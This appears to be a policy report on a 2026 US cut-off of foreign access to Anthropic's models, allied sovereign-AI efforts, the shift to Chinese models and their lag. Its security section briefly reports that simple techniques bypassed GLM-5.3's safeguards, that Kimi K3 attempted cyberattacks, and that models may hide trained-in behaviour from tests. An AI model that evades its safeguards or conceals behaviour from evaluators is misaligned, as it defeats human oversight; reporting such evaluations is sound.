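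Anthropic had promised the access three months earlier, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). The promise was therefore made close to the date of the June order, which may explain part of the delay. By September, Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which the EU could not use. Five months of talks had therefore got one agency a model that was no longer the latest. The talks did little to lower *p*, because the Commerce Department can still take away any access Anthropic grants.

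On 1 July, the day after Washington lifted the controls, European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that the EU's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation", according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. He said the EU wanted to intensify its talks with Anthropic and had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. An EU delegation was in the United States to plan a wider dialogue on frontier models, chip supply and cybersecurity.

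This matters for influence over AI rules because the EU's laws contain some of the main deployment standards. If Brussels had weakened them in return for Mythos, conditions on access would have directly changed Europe's rules. ENISA had the model ten weeks after Regnier's statement, so refusing to weaken the laws did not prevent a deal, unless the EU made concessions in private. The EU had an advantage that smaller partners lack, because Anthropic wants to sell in its large market and has to deal with its regulators anyway.

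The United Arab Emirates asked for a role in setting the controls, a more ambitious request than an exemption. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, told Axios that trusted partners should take part in controlling these technologies, so that countries apply similar standards instead of having them imposed. Washington could withdraw an exemption whenever it chose, but helping to set the controls would let the Emirates object before a cut-off. In return, the country would presumably enforce them at home. Washington would give up some freedom of action but could gain help with enforcement in the Gulf.

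Canada's experience shows that a deal with a company does not guarantee continued access. Anthropic had given the Canadian government access to Mythos earlier in June, according to *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI* (Rieger, 2026). The order on 12 June then barred Canadians, along with all other foreigners, from Mythos 5.

### Building at home

The largest plan for home-grown capacity is the European Technological Sovereignty Package. The European Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026) describes its four parts: two proposed laws (the Chips Act 2.0 and the Cloud and AI Development Act), an open-source strategy, and a roadmap for digital technology in the energy system. One aim is to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years.

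*The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) puts the planned investment at €422 billion over a decade and notes that the European Commission had not confirmed how to finance it. *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026), by the European digital-policy think tank Open Future, lists €120 billion for semiconductors, €200 billion for data centres, €100 billion for cloud services, AI and very large AI computing sites, and €2 billion for open-source software. These figures are mostly targets for how much money the plan should attract, rather than money Europe has spent. The Commission hopes that a smaller amount of public money will draw in private investors, and its main instrument would be a new fund in the EU budget for 2028 to 2034.

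The Cloud and AI Development Act would also use public contracts to favour suppliers that Europe controls. *EU Unveils Sweeping Tech Sovereignty Push, Balancing Autonomy with Openness* (Jahangir, 2026) describes plans to exclude cloud companies that fail new sovereignty criteria. But Nolan reports that only about 10 percent of cloud contracts would carry a strong European standard, and any supplier could compete for the rest.

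Critics think this is too little. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who founded an initiative for European technology, called the package "very feeble" and said the Commission had weakened it under pressure from Washington. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a study by Irion and Zuzanna Warso (2026), concludes that the act is more likely to preserve the status quo than to build up a European alternative. Some stakeholders, mostly from outside the EU, instead consider the proposal discriminatory, according to the European Parliament's briefing *Cloud and AI development act* (2026).

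In November the act was still a proposal. Members of the European Parliament wanted it to give Europe more control over essential technologies and help its companies compete abroad, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). The final version could be stronger than the Commission's draft.

Britain's plan for a sovereign model came from industry. RUSI reports that a coalition including the defence companies BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced in June that it would design the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". The coalition would still have to train the model, which would take far more computing power than most defence companies own.

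British politicians drew different lessons from the cut-off. Nolan quotes the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who called Britain's own AI capability the central question for its defence. Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, criticised Britain for putting safety ahead of competitive AI capacity. If that view spreads, restricting access could weaken an ally's safety rules even if the ally never replaces its American models.

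South Korea's government has backed a model that people can already use, called A.X K1. A consortium led by the phone company SK Telecom trained it from scratch for Korean language and culture, according to the online edition of *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed AI projects from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The initial training took about 73 days on up to 1,536 Nvidia chips. SK Telecom obtained the chips itself, and the government gave the project grants of undisclosed size. The weights are free to download, and companies may use them commercially.

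India has spread its effort more widely, with 11 projects by mid-2026, the most of any country in the index. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts four new computing programmes there in the first half of the year, including one of India's largest AI clusters. An international AI summit in Delhi in February also featured two Indian models, Sarvam and Param2. In *US embargo reignites global sovereign AI push after Anthropic models shut down*, Whitford, Patel and Newman (2026) reported from India and Europe that the June cut-off had revived the argument for such projects. In *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, Joshi (2026) draws on India and the Emirates to argue that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most countries, but that they need not simply depend on the United States or China.

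The Emirates has spent more on working hardware. CNAS lists a government cloud in Abu Dhabi as operational, with a budget of $3.54 billion and more than 4,000 advanced Nvidia chips. The cloud keeps sensitive government data inside the emirate, but the American company Oracle operates it. If Washington cut off a hosted model, Abu Dhabi could run a downloaded one on these machines. The cloud would help much less if Washington pressured Oracle or Nvidia.

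Canada is at an earlier stage. According to the OECD, it launched a national strategy called AI for All in June 2026, with sovereign infrastructure as one of its six pillars. The World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026) reports that more than 60 countries have published a national AI strategy, but only a handful have backed theirs with money for sovereign computing.

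A domestic model can reduce *L* without matching frontier models. Switzerland trained a modest model called Apertus from scratch, and the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents. CNAS reports that it does this better than Llama Scout, a model from the American company Meta. If a government with a domestic model like this lost access to its American one, it would do worse at harder tasks but could keep translating documents.

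### Adopting open-weight models

Adapting someone else's open-weight model is much cheaper than training one. A government downloads the weights, trains the model further on local texts and runs it on computers it controls. Nobody can withdraw that copy, so the method reduces *L* wherever the model comes from.

Singapore has built part of its national AI programme on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The programme's SEA-LION models serve Southeast Asian languages. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, written under the name consensusdrift by a co-author of the CNAS index, dates the launch of SEA-LION to late 2023 and lists it as the only government-backed project to use Qwen before 2025.

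The Emirates did something similar in September 2025, when G42 and a university in Abu Dhabi released K2-Think, a reasoning model built on the Chinese model Qwen 2.5. G42 had earlier given up its Huawei equipment to get American chips, but Washington's conditions evidently did not stop it from using a Chinese model. A government that wants to spread its standards through chip deals would also have to include rules about models in those deals.

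Most governments that adapt an open-weight model still choose an American one. CNAS found Meta's Llama in 14 of the 25 projects that disclose which model they started from, followed by France's Mistral, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. Open weights reduce these countries' risk of a sudden cut-off while letting them keep using American technology, but they still depend on the developers for better versions. Consensusdrift notes that Meta has declined to release the weights of its Muse Spark model in its current form and that Alibaba has also signalled a more closed approach.

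Governments have also added to the supply of open-weight models. In the first edition of the index, 43 of 50 language-model projects had released their weights or promised to. When one country pays for an open-weight model, others get a possible backup for little more than the cost of running it.

### Pooling with other countries

Sharing a standby system can make it affordable. Suppose it costs 50 a year and is worth 14 a year to each of five governments, as in the example above. None of them would buy it alone, but if they split the bill, each pays 10 a year for something worth 14.

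Nolan reports that after the cut-off, Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed that the EU pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain through a consortium. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor of technology and regulation, also favoured alliances of like-minded countries over trying to outbuild the United States, and she supported smaller models that need less computing power. A coalition of "middle powers" had already been a prominent idea at the Delhi summit in February.

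Most existing projects are regional. EU countries share supercomputers and AI centres through a programme called EuroHPC, and are training a joint model, OpenEuroLLM. One EuroHPC centre, in the Spanish region of Galicia, will specialise in health. It has a budget of about $97 million and was still in development when CNAS last updated its index. In South Africa, the University of Cape Town is setting up computing power for African researchers with a grant of about $4.2 million. The university hopes to have 300 users at five or more institutions by the project's third year, which would help universities but would not be enough to keep a government running if its access to AI were cut off.

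Pooling can also leave countries dependent on a foreign government again. If five countries share a data centre in one of them, the other four depend on the host's government. They may trust it more than they trust Washington, but until June Canada and Britain had little reason to expect an American order against Canadian and British citizens. Sharing an open-weight model avoids this problem because each partner can keep a copy.

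### Counting sovereign AI projects

The August 2026 edition of the CNAS index lists 184 sovereign AI projects in 67 countries, up from a single project in January 2023. It is a better source than *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026), a Brookings commentary from 1 July that reports some 135 government-funded projects in some 46 countries. The origin of those figures is uncertain. The nearest match is the index's first edition, from April 2026, which lists 139 projects but in 56 jurisdictions.

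CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) counts a project only if it has a documented government commitment, meaningful public support and an explicit national purpose. Where a budget is public, the government's share must be at least $2 million for infrastructure, or $250,000 for a model or dataset. The index excludes the United States and China, and it does not count a government that only buys access to a commercial model.

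These rules exclude speeches with no project behind them, but a project can qualify before anyone has built anything. CNAS classifies projects as announced, in procurement, in development or operational, and warns that announced projects may never be built. Its spending totals include all four stages. The ten biggest spenders account for about 90 percent of disclosed spending, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds. Forty percent of the countries are each backing only one project. The count is therefore good evidence that many governments want more control, but much weaker evidence that many could do without American models.

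### Which plans came before the June order?

Very little of this activity can be an effect of the cut-off on 12 June 2026. The table gives the date and stage of the main cases:

| Government action | When it began | Stage reached | Effect of the June order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's SEA-LION | Late 2023 | Built on Qwen by January 2026 | No |
| EU sovereignty package | Draghi report in 2024; proposal on 3 June 2026 | Cloud and AI law still a proposal in November | No |
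| South Korea's A.X K1 | Grants numbered 2025 | In use | No |
| UAE's K2-Think | Released September 2025 | Weights public | No |
| India's Sarvam and Param2 | In the CNAS index since 2025 | On show in February 2026 | No |
| EU talks on Mythos | About April 2026 | ENISA testing Mythos 5 | No, but the order may have delayed them |
| UK industry's sovereign model | June 2026 | Agreement to design it | Unlikely |
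| Canada's AI for All | June 2026 | Published strategy | Unlikely |
| British and EU requests for exemptions | June 2026 | Lifted controls made them unnecessary | Yes |
| UAE request to share in setting controls | Early July 2026 | Request | Probably |

The European Commission published the EU package nine days before the order, after several delays. The package therefore could not have been a response to the cut-off, although it is the case commentators most often link to it. RUSI's *Europe Means Business on Cloud and AI Sovereignty* treats the package as a response to a 2024 report on Europe's competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank. The British and Canadian announcements came so close to the order that they were probably based on months of earlier work.

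Governments were hedging against American policy well before June. In February, CNAS (2026) wrote that many countries were preparing for Washington to change its rules, restrict access or exploit their dependence. In April, another CNAS commentary described fears of "kill switches" in American technology as possibly exaggerated. Chatham House, a London think tank, points to a 2018 US law that can force American companies to hand over data they store abroad. Tariffs and American demands for Greenland had added to the unease in Europe, where some governments had already begun moving public services off Microsoft software.

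The movement towards sovereign AI therefore predates the order, but the order may have raised governments' estimates of *p*, since an American kill switch had been a theoretical worry until Washington used one. That would make existing plans easier to fund and defend, but the effect is hard to measure. The August edition of the CNAS index covers projects only up to the end of June, less than three weeks after the order.

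Kerry's experience suggests that the effects could take years to appear. He was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about American surveillance. President Obama reassured Americans that the surveillance did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. The administration later declassified many documents and added safeguards for foreigners, but the EU's highest court still struck down two agreements on transferring data to the United States. The June order also treated Americans and foreigners differently, although it lasted only 18 days.

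CNAS counted 41 new projects in the first half of 2026, down from 51 in the previous six months. A much higher number in the second half would suggest that the order sped up new projects, especially if they were models and not data centres that governments had planned long before it.

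## Did users move to Chinese models because access was restricted?

Software developers can often switch models by changing a line of code, while governments take years to build alternatives. If restrictions push people towards Chinese systems, developers should be among the first to move. Their use of Chinese models surged in June 2026, the month of the suspension, but nobody has shown that the suspension caused the surge. Low prices and new Chinese models could explain most of it.

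### The surge on OpenRouter

The main evidence comes from OpenRouter, an American company that lets developers use more than 400 models through a single service. It measures use in tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. According to KrASIA's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions*, first published by Nikkei Asia, Chinese models processed 25 trillion tokens on the platform in the last week of June, more than double the figure for the end of May. That was 78 percent more than American models processed, which puts the American total at about 14 trillion.

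The article argues that more companies adopted Chinese models because the order made sudden cut-offs seem much more likely, but it doesn't test this. Its headline is about US firms, while the 25 trillion tokens came from OpenRouter users worldwide.

Chinese models' token use doubled in about four weeks, which was fast even for OpenRouter. The platform's weekly total for all models grew from 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), to 44.6 trillion in early June, according to Digital Today. That is growth of roughly 40 percent every four weeks. At that rate, Chinese models would have reached about 17 trillion tokens by the end of June. Something probably sped up their growth, although they had been gaining share for months and so were already growing faster than the platform.

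Several outlets have published longer series. For all users, Gülen's *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (2026) gives a figure for February, and Yicai Global published two later counts in *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) and *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). For US companies alone, Human Progress' *Chinese AI models are gaining ground with US companies* quotes figures from CNBC, and eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) cites Bloomberg.

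| Period | Whose use | Chinese models on OpenRouter |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | US companies | 4.5% of tokens |
| Start of 2026 | All users | Less than half the American total |
| From 8 February 2026 | US companies | Above 30% every week, with a peak of 46% |
| Late February 2026 | All users | 61% of tokens |
| Last week of June 2026 | All users | 25 trillion tokens, against about 14 trillion for American models |
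| July 2026 | US companies | About 60% of tokens |
| 7–13 September 2026 | All users | 61 trillion, against 22 trillion |
| 16–22 November 2026 | All users, nine most-used models only | 111 trillion, against 19 trillion |

Much of the rise came before the order. According to Yicai, the week ending 22 November was the thirtieth in a row in which Chinese models led, so the run began in the week ending 3 May, almost six weeks before the order. At the start of June, Tunguz, a venture capitalist, found that open-weight models already accounted for 69 percent of the tokens that could be classed as open or closed. Most of the popular open-weight models, though not all, are Chinese.

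### What else happened in June

Companies that switched to Chinese models usually give price as the reason. GLM and Kimi, two Chinese model families, cost about one-twentieth as much per token as Anthropic's latest models. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, moved much of its AI work to them, and its chief executive wrote on 27 June that this and other measures had cut its AI bill nearly in half. Lindy AI, a start-up, said that replacing Anthropic's models with DeepSeek's cut the cost of running its assistant by 90 percent.

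Chinese models had long been cheap, so low prices alone can't explain a jump in one particular month. But American pricing was changing, and Digital Today links the gap between the two countries' models to several US companies' move away from flat-rate subscriptions. Customers who start paying per token have a new reason to look for cheaper models.

The Chinese company Z.ai also released GLM-5.2 within days of the order. It came fifth out of about 500 models in a test of roughly 9,000 problems, ahead of Google's. Tunguz found that use of open-weight models tends to jump when new ones appear and then stay at the higher level, so the release alone could have caused a lasting increase starting in mid-June.

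The effects of the cut-off and of GLM-5.2's release are hard to separate because Z.ai used the cut-off to advertise its model. *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) quotes the company's statement that frontier intelligence should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment". Z.ai's shares rose by more than 30 percent on the first trading day after the cut-off. Some developers may have tried GLM-5.2 because it was good and cheap, but heard about it because of the cut-off.

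OpenRouter gives two reasons for the growth in Chinese models' share over the whole year. The first is the rise of AI agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to finish a task. An agent rereads its instructions and earlier work at every step, so small differences in price add up. Agents sent 19 percent of the platform's tokens in December 2025 and 79 percent in November 2026. Their weekly use first exceeded that of people in the week of 2 February 2026, around the time the Chinese share among US companies passed 30 percent. The second reason is that open-weight models became good enough for this kind of work during the year.

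### How to isolate the effect of access

The June order did not create a natural experiment, in which an event changes conditions for one group and leaves a similar group alone. Anthropic switched the two models off for Americans as well, so no group of users kept them. The order was otherwise promising for such a study because it was sudden and few users can have expected it.

The models had also been out for only three days (Stan, 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*), so few users had come to rely on them. Most people who lost Fable could go back to whatever they had used the week before. The obvious replacements for the hardest work were other American frontier models, but Google's and OpenAI's shares on OpenRouter shrank in June. Users looking for the nearest substitute for Fable would have pushed those shares up. Either people had become wary of American suppliers,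 or they were mainly trying to save money.

Wariness is still measurable in principle. The order was aimed at foreigners, so a developer in Toronto had more reason than one in Texas to fear a repeat. Let *F* be the Chinese share of tokens among foreign users and *U* the share among Americans, each measured before and after the order:

extra effect on foreigners = (*F* after − *F* before) − (*U* after − *U* before)

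As an invented example, if Chinese models' share rose from 50 to 65 percent among foreign users and from 40 to 50 percent among Americans, the order's extra effect on foreign users would be 15 − 10, or 5 percentage points. Subtracting the American change removes whatever affected both groups equally, such as the release of GLM-5.2. This method, called difference in differences, works only if the two shares would have risen by the same amount without the order. It would also miss the effect of any fear that Americans shared, so it might understate the order's total effect. The comparison would have to exclude users in China, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models there.

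A second comparison could be between customers who had mostly used Anthropic's models and those who had mostly used Google's. If losing access mattered, Anthropic's customers should have shifted more of their use to Chinese models. A third could compare Chinese open-weight models with those from other countries. Fear of an American cut-off is as good a reason to choose a French model as a Chinese one, so a surge limited to the cheapest Chinese models would suggest that customers switched because of price.

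Nobody appears to have published any of these comparisons. OpenRouter is probably best placed to make them, because it can follow the same accounts over time.

Public figures allow only a rough version of the first comparison. Among all users, Chinese models had 61 percent of tokens in late February and about 64 percent of the combined Chinese and American total at the end of June. Among US companies, the share rose from somewhere between 30 and 46 percent to about 60 percent in July. American companies therefore seem to have moved more than everyone else, whereas fear of a ban on foreigners should have moved foreign users more. The comparison is weak evidence, because outlets calculated the shares differently and other things changed in the months between the two dates. Still, it suggests that the much-quoted US figures are poor evidence about allies.

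### After access returned

The Chinese lead grew in July, even though the two missing models were back. If users had left only because those models were missing, some should have returned then. *The AI 'death zone' is here* (Minevich, 2026) reports that Chinese models held all five top places on OpenRouter for the first time that month. The gap was even wider in the September and November counts.

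The shift lasted, but that doesn't identify its cause. Users would stay away from American models after July whether they had lost trust in American suppliers or found a cheaper model that worked. Use of American models also kept growing for a while, from about 14 trillion tokens a week at the end of June to about 22 trillion in mid-September. Much of the growth in Chinese models was therefore additional use, probably by agents, rather than use diverted from American models.

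The lead also depends heavily on one product. In the week ending 22 November, a low-cost DeepSeek model processed 65 trillion of the 111 trillion tokens counted for Chinese models. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* shows the same model at 77.8 trillion in early December, down 28 percent, or about 30 trillion tokens. That drop is larger than the total for all Chinese models in the last week of June. Developers who can move that much work so quickly have not committed to a Chinese supplier.

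OpenRouter is an American company, so its figures may also miss some of the users who reacted most strongly to fear of Washington. WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* reports that many people use Chinese models through paid hosting firms that keep user data in the United States. This may ease worries about Beijing, but an American host has to obey American export orders. A foreign company that seriously wanted protection from those orders would download the weights or use a host outside the United States, and would then disappear from OpenRouter's figures.

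### Website visits in 135 countries

The broadest study of where people use American and Chinese models covers an earlier period. *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, examined visits to seven American and thirteen Chinese AI services in 135 countries from April 2024 to August 2025. It used estimates from Similarweb, a company that samples web traffic from devices around the world. Similarweb keeps its sampling methods private, so Wang and Siler-Evans could not check them for bias.

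Chinese services had about 3 percent of visits to AI services before January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a free model that came close to the best American ones. Two months later they had 13 percent, and monthly visits to them had risen from 136 million to 763 million. Visits to American services also kept rising. By August the Chinese share had fallen to about 6 percent, and American services had 93 percent.

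In that episode, one good release quadrupled the Chinese share without any American cut-off, and most of the gain was gone by the end of the summer. A surge in June 2026, after GLM-5.2, would therefore have been unsurprising even without a cut-off.

The gains were largest in Russia and in parts of the Middle East, Africa and South America. They were smaller in Europe, Australia and most of Asia, where many governments are American allies or partners. In 2025, at least, America's allies were among the least likely to take up Chinese models. Chinese models tended to have higher shares in poorer countries after R1, but income per person accounted for only about 6 percent of the variation between countries (a correlation of −0.25).

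Wang and Siler-Evans looked at three possible reasons for the pattern:

- **Price:** Chinese models cost between a sixth and a quarter as much as American ones in July 2025. But every major service had a free version, and about 98 percent of ChatGPT's users paid nothing.
- **Language:** American models had traditionally supported more languages, but the Chinese ones had nearly caught up. Alibaba's Qwen went from 26 languages to 119 in one generation.
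- **Diplomacy:** Chinese embassies had announced 401 activities to promote AI cooperation since 2015, against 304 from American embassies. The researchers doubted that this affected which chatbot ordinary people opened.

They concluded that none of the three explained much. They thought weaker performance had probably held Chinese models back until R1, and that it was still unclear what drove users' choices after that. The finding on price seems to contradict Coinbase's experience, but the study mostly counted people who are never billed for their use, unlike developers, who are billed every month.

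The study also covers an earlier withdrawal of access, when ChatGPT stopped serving China in July 2024. This had a negligible effect on ChatGPT's growth worldwide, so users elsewhere evidently didn't take it as a warning. But a company leaving China is weak evidence of how allies react when Washington cuts off their access.

RAND's series ends ten months before the June order, and it does not seem to have a public successor. A count of visits by country for May to August 2026 would help show whether ordinary users in allied countries changed which models they used.

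### Why the measures disagree

In August 2025, Chinese models had about 6 percent of website visits and about 16 percent of OpenRouter's tokens. Both figures could be right, because they cover different users. Visits come mostly from people typing questions into a browser, while OpenRouter's tokens come from developers and, increasingly, their agents.

Agents distort the comparison considerably. In October 2026, the average request from an agent on OpenRouter used 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a person. A thousand people asking ten questions each would use about 35 million tokens. One agent would use the same number in about 400 requests, which would take about an hour at the typical gap of 8.5 seconds between requests. A count of website visits would include at least a thousand from the people and none from the agent.

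| Measure | Result | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Website visits, August 2025 | Chinese services about 6%, American 93% | Phone apps, developers' software, downloaded models |
| App downloads, June 2025 | DeepSeek about a tenth of ChatGPT and Gemini combined | Whether people keep using the app |
| OpenRouter tokens, late November 2026 | Open-weight models 78% | Everyone who buys directly from a developer or large cloud company |
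| OpenRouter spending, 2026 | Closed models nearly three-quarters | Free use, and the same direct buyers |

Downloaded models are the hardest to count, and they matter most to anyone worried about being cut off. RAND mentions data from Ollama, a tool for running models on one's own computer, in which American and Chinese models were about equal. But the comparison includes DeepSeek R1, which was released in January 2025, and RAND's source is a blog post dated May 2024, so either the date or the comparison must be wrong.

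The last two rows of the table describe the same platform but seem to have different winners. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenRouter's data, seven of the ten biggest open-weight developers are Chinese, and they account for 83 percent of open-weight tokens. Chinese companies therefore handle most of the volume but receive a small part of the money. According to Minevich, Anthropic accounts for about 12 percent of OpenRouter's tokens but roughly half of its spending. Customers send large amounts of routine work to cheap models and still pay a lot for American ones when a task is difficult.

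### Revenue and foreign customers

American companies look stronger in Ramp's spending data than in OpenRouter's token counts. Ramp, which tracks what its business customers spend on AI, found in August that Anthropic and OpenAI still dominated purchases by American firms. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) describes Ramp's data as showing at least a minor shift towards alternatives. These buyers are also American, so their spending doesn't show how foreign users reacted to the restrictions.

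Anthropic's revenue grew quickly through the summer. Sacra's *Anthropic* puts it at $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second, which included most of the suspension, and $17.0 billion in the third. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) emphasizes that growth fell from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. But a company that had just more than doubled its sales in three months would struggle to do so again even without an export order. In dollars, quarterly revenue rose by $6.8 billion in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third.

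Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that government actions could cost it revenue and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Companies list such risks whether or not the harm has happened, so the warning is not evidence that foreign customers left.

The foreign share of sales would be a better test. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) updated the company's accounts on 2 November. 东方财富网's *Anthropic前三季度美国市场营收235亿美元 国际市场营收98亿美元* (2026), citing the company's securities filing, reports revenue of $23.5 billion from the United States and $9.8 billion from other countries in the first nine months of the year. Foreign customers supplied about 29 percent of the total.

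That share is much lower than Claude's usage would suggest. In September 2025 Anthropic said that nearly 80 percent of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States (Malay Mail, 2025). But consumers bring in relatively little of Anthropic's revenue. RAND attributes about 85 percent of it to developers and businesses that connect their own software to the company's models. Washington could therefore anger a large majority of Claude's consumer users while putting less than a third of Anthropic's revenue at risk.

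A nine-month total cannot show a change in the middle of the year. If foreign customers left because of the order, the foreign share should have fallen between the second and third quarters, or at least grown more slowly than it otherwise would have. But a fall would not show where the customers went. For example, Japan suggested after the cut-off that it might turn to OpenAI for help with its cyber defences, in which case Anthropic would have lost a customer to another American company rather than a Chinese one.

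## How dependable are the alternatives to American models?

A government that moves its tax office or cyber defences to another model will probably stay with it for years, so it needs to know how good the model is, what it costs to run, whether it is safe and who could cut off access to it. Chinese open-weight models are now good enough for most office work, but access to later versions is uncertain, and in cyber defence falling even a few months behind can matter.

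### How far behind are Chinese models?

The estimate commentators often give, that China is seven months behind the United States, dates from spring 2026 or earlier. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* repeated it after DeepSeek released its V4 model, which the company placed three to six months behind the frontier. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, estimated eight months for the same model, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). CAISI also saw the gap widening, while an independent index showed the gap roughly steady, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

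Measurements from late 2026 show a smaller gap in general ability. For each major open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how much earlier a public closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier.

The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, but it grows daily until a better open-weight model comes out. Averages are steadier, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months in early 2026. These comparisons leave out models that American companies have built but not released, so the true lag may be longer.

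Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) arrives at a similar lag by comparing the length of the tasks that models can finish. In September, closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones could, and the limit for closed models had been doubling every 5.5 months. At that rate, a 1.74-fold increase takes log₂(1.74) × 5.5 months, which puts open models about 4.4 months behind.

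The ranking can change quickly. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that in October Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and three points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. By 4 December it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026). Newer American models had come out in between, but Artificial Analysis also changes the tests in this index from one version to the next, so some of the drop may come from the scoring.

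The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives its titular estimate for Z.ai's GLM-5.3. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated the gap at four to seven months, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the gap has broadly held since.

| Measured by | Date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
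| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4, general ability | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Early 2026 | Best open-weight models, general ability | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Open models, length of task | 4.4 months |
| Barry | Autumn 2026 | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 3 months |
| AISI | December 2026 | Open-weight models, cyberattack tasks | About 4–7 months |

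### The cost of running a free model

Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens through Moonshot's own service. That is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 but the same price as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, so a Chinese model is not always cheaper.

A government that wants protection from a cut-off has to run the model itself, which costs more. The previous version, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion weights. Storing them at one byte each would take all the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips, and running the model takes more memory still. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), an August paper from the University of Surrey, estimates that a national facility for running such models would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Most governments could afford that, but it is a lot to pay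 for a system that may be on standby much of the time.

### Security

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that Chinese models can behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary tests may miss. It compared them with network equipment from Huawei, which American carriers kept buying because it was cheap and worked, until Congress had to pay to remove it. The committee wants Washington to support an American alternative, so it has a reason to emphasise the risks. Still, users cannot easily rule out hidden behaviour in a model if they did not see how it was trained.

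The risk depends on where the model runs. A ministry that uses Moonshot's hosted service sends its documents to a Chinese company. Running the downloaded weights on its own machines avoids this, but does not remove anything that training put into the model, such as a hidden flaw or a political slant. The Little Tech Association, an American start-up group, made a similar distinction in July. It accepted stricter rules for models that an adversary's companies control or operate remotely, but opposed them for published weights that run domestically.

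Chinese models also tend to have weak safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, which sells a competing product, but the UK and US government institutes likewise found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

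A country that trusts neither Beijing nor Washington can now download a strong American model that Washington cannot recall. The committee complained on 20 November that the United States had no open-weight model at the price and performance buyers wanted. Eleven days later, Amazon published the weights of Ergo. Raschka puts Ergo 177 days behind the closed frontier, about three months further back than the Chinese model Kimi, so an ally that chooses Ergo to avoid a Chinese supplier accepts that extra lag.

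### What Beijing could withhold

A downloaded model keeps working but falls behind newer ones. If Moonshot released no models after Kimi K3.1 Pro and no other open-weight model replaced it, a government using it would be about 15 months behind the frontier by December 2027, assuming American companies kept up their pace.

Moonshot usually offers a model as a hosted service first and publishes the weights later. Kimi K3 came out on 16 July with the weights promised for 27 July, and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 23 October with the weights following on 4 November. In the 11 or 12 days between those dates, the company or the Chinese government could have decided to keep the weights private.

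*AI's new gatekeepers* (Li, 2026) reports that by the middle of 2026 both governments were tightening control of frontier models and increasingly wanted a say in when companies released them and who could use them. Alibaba, as noted earlier, has also signalled that it will publish less.

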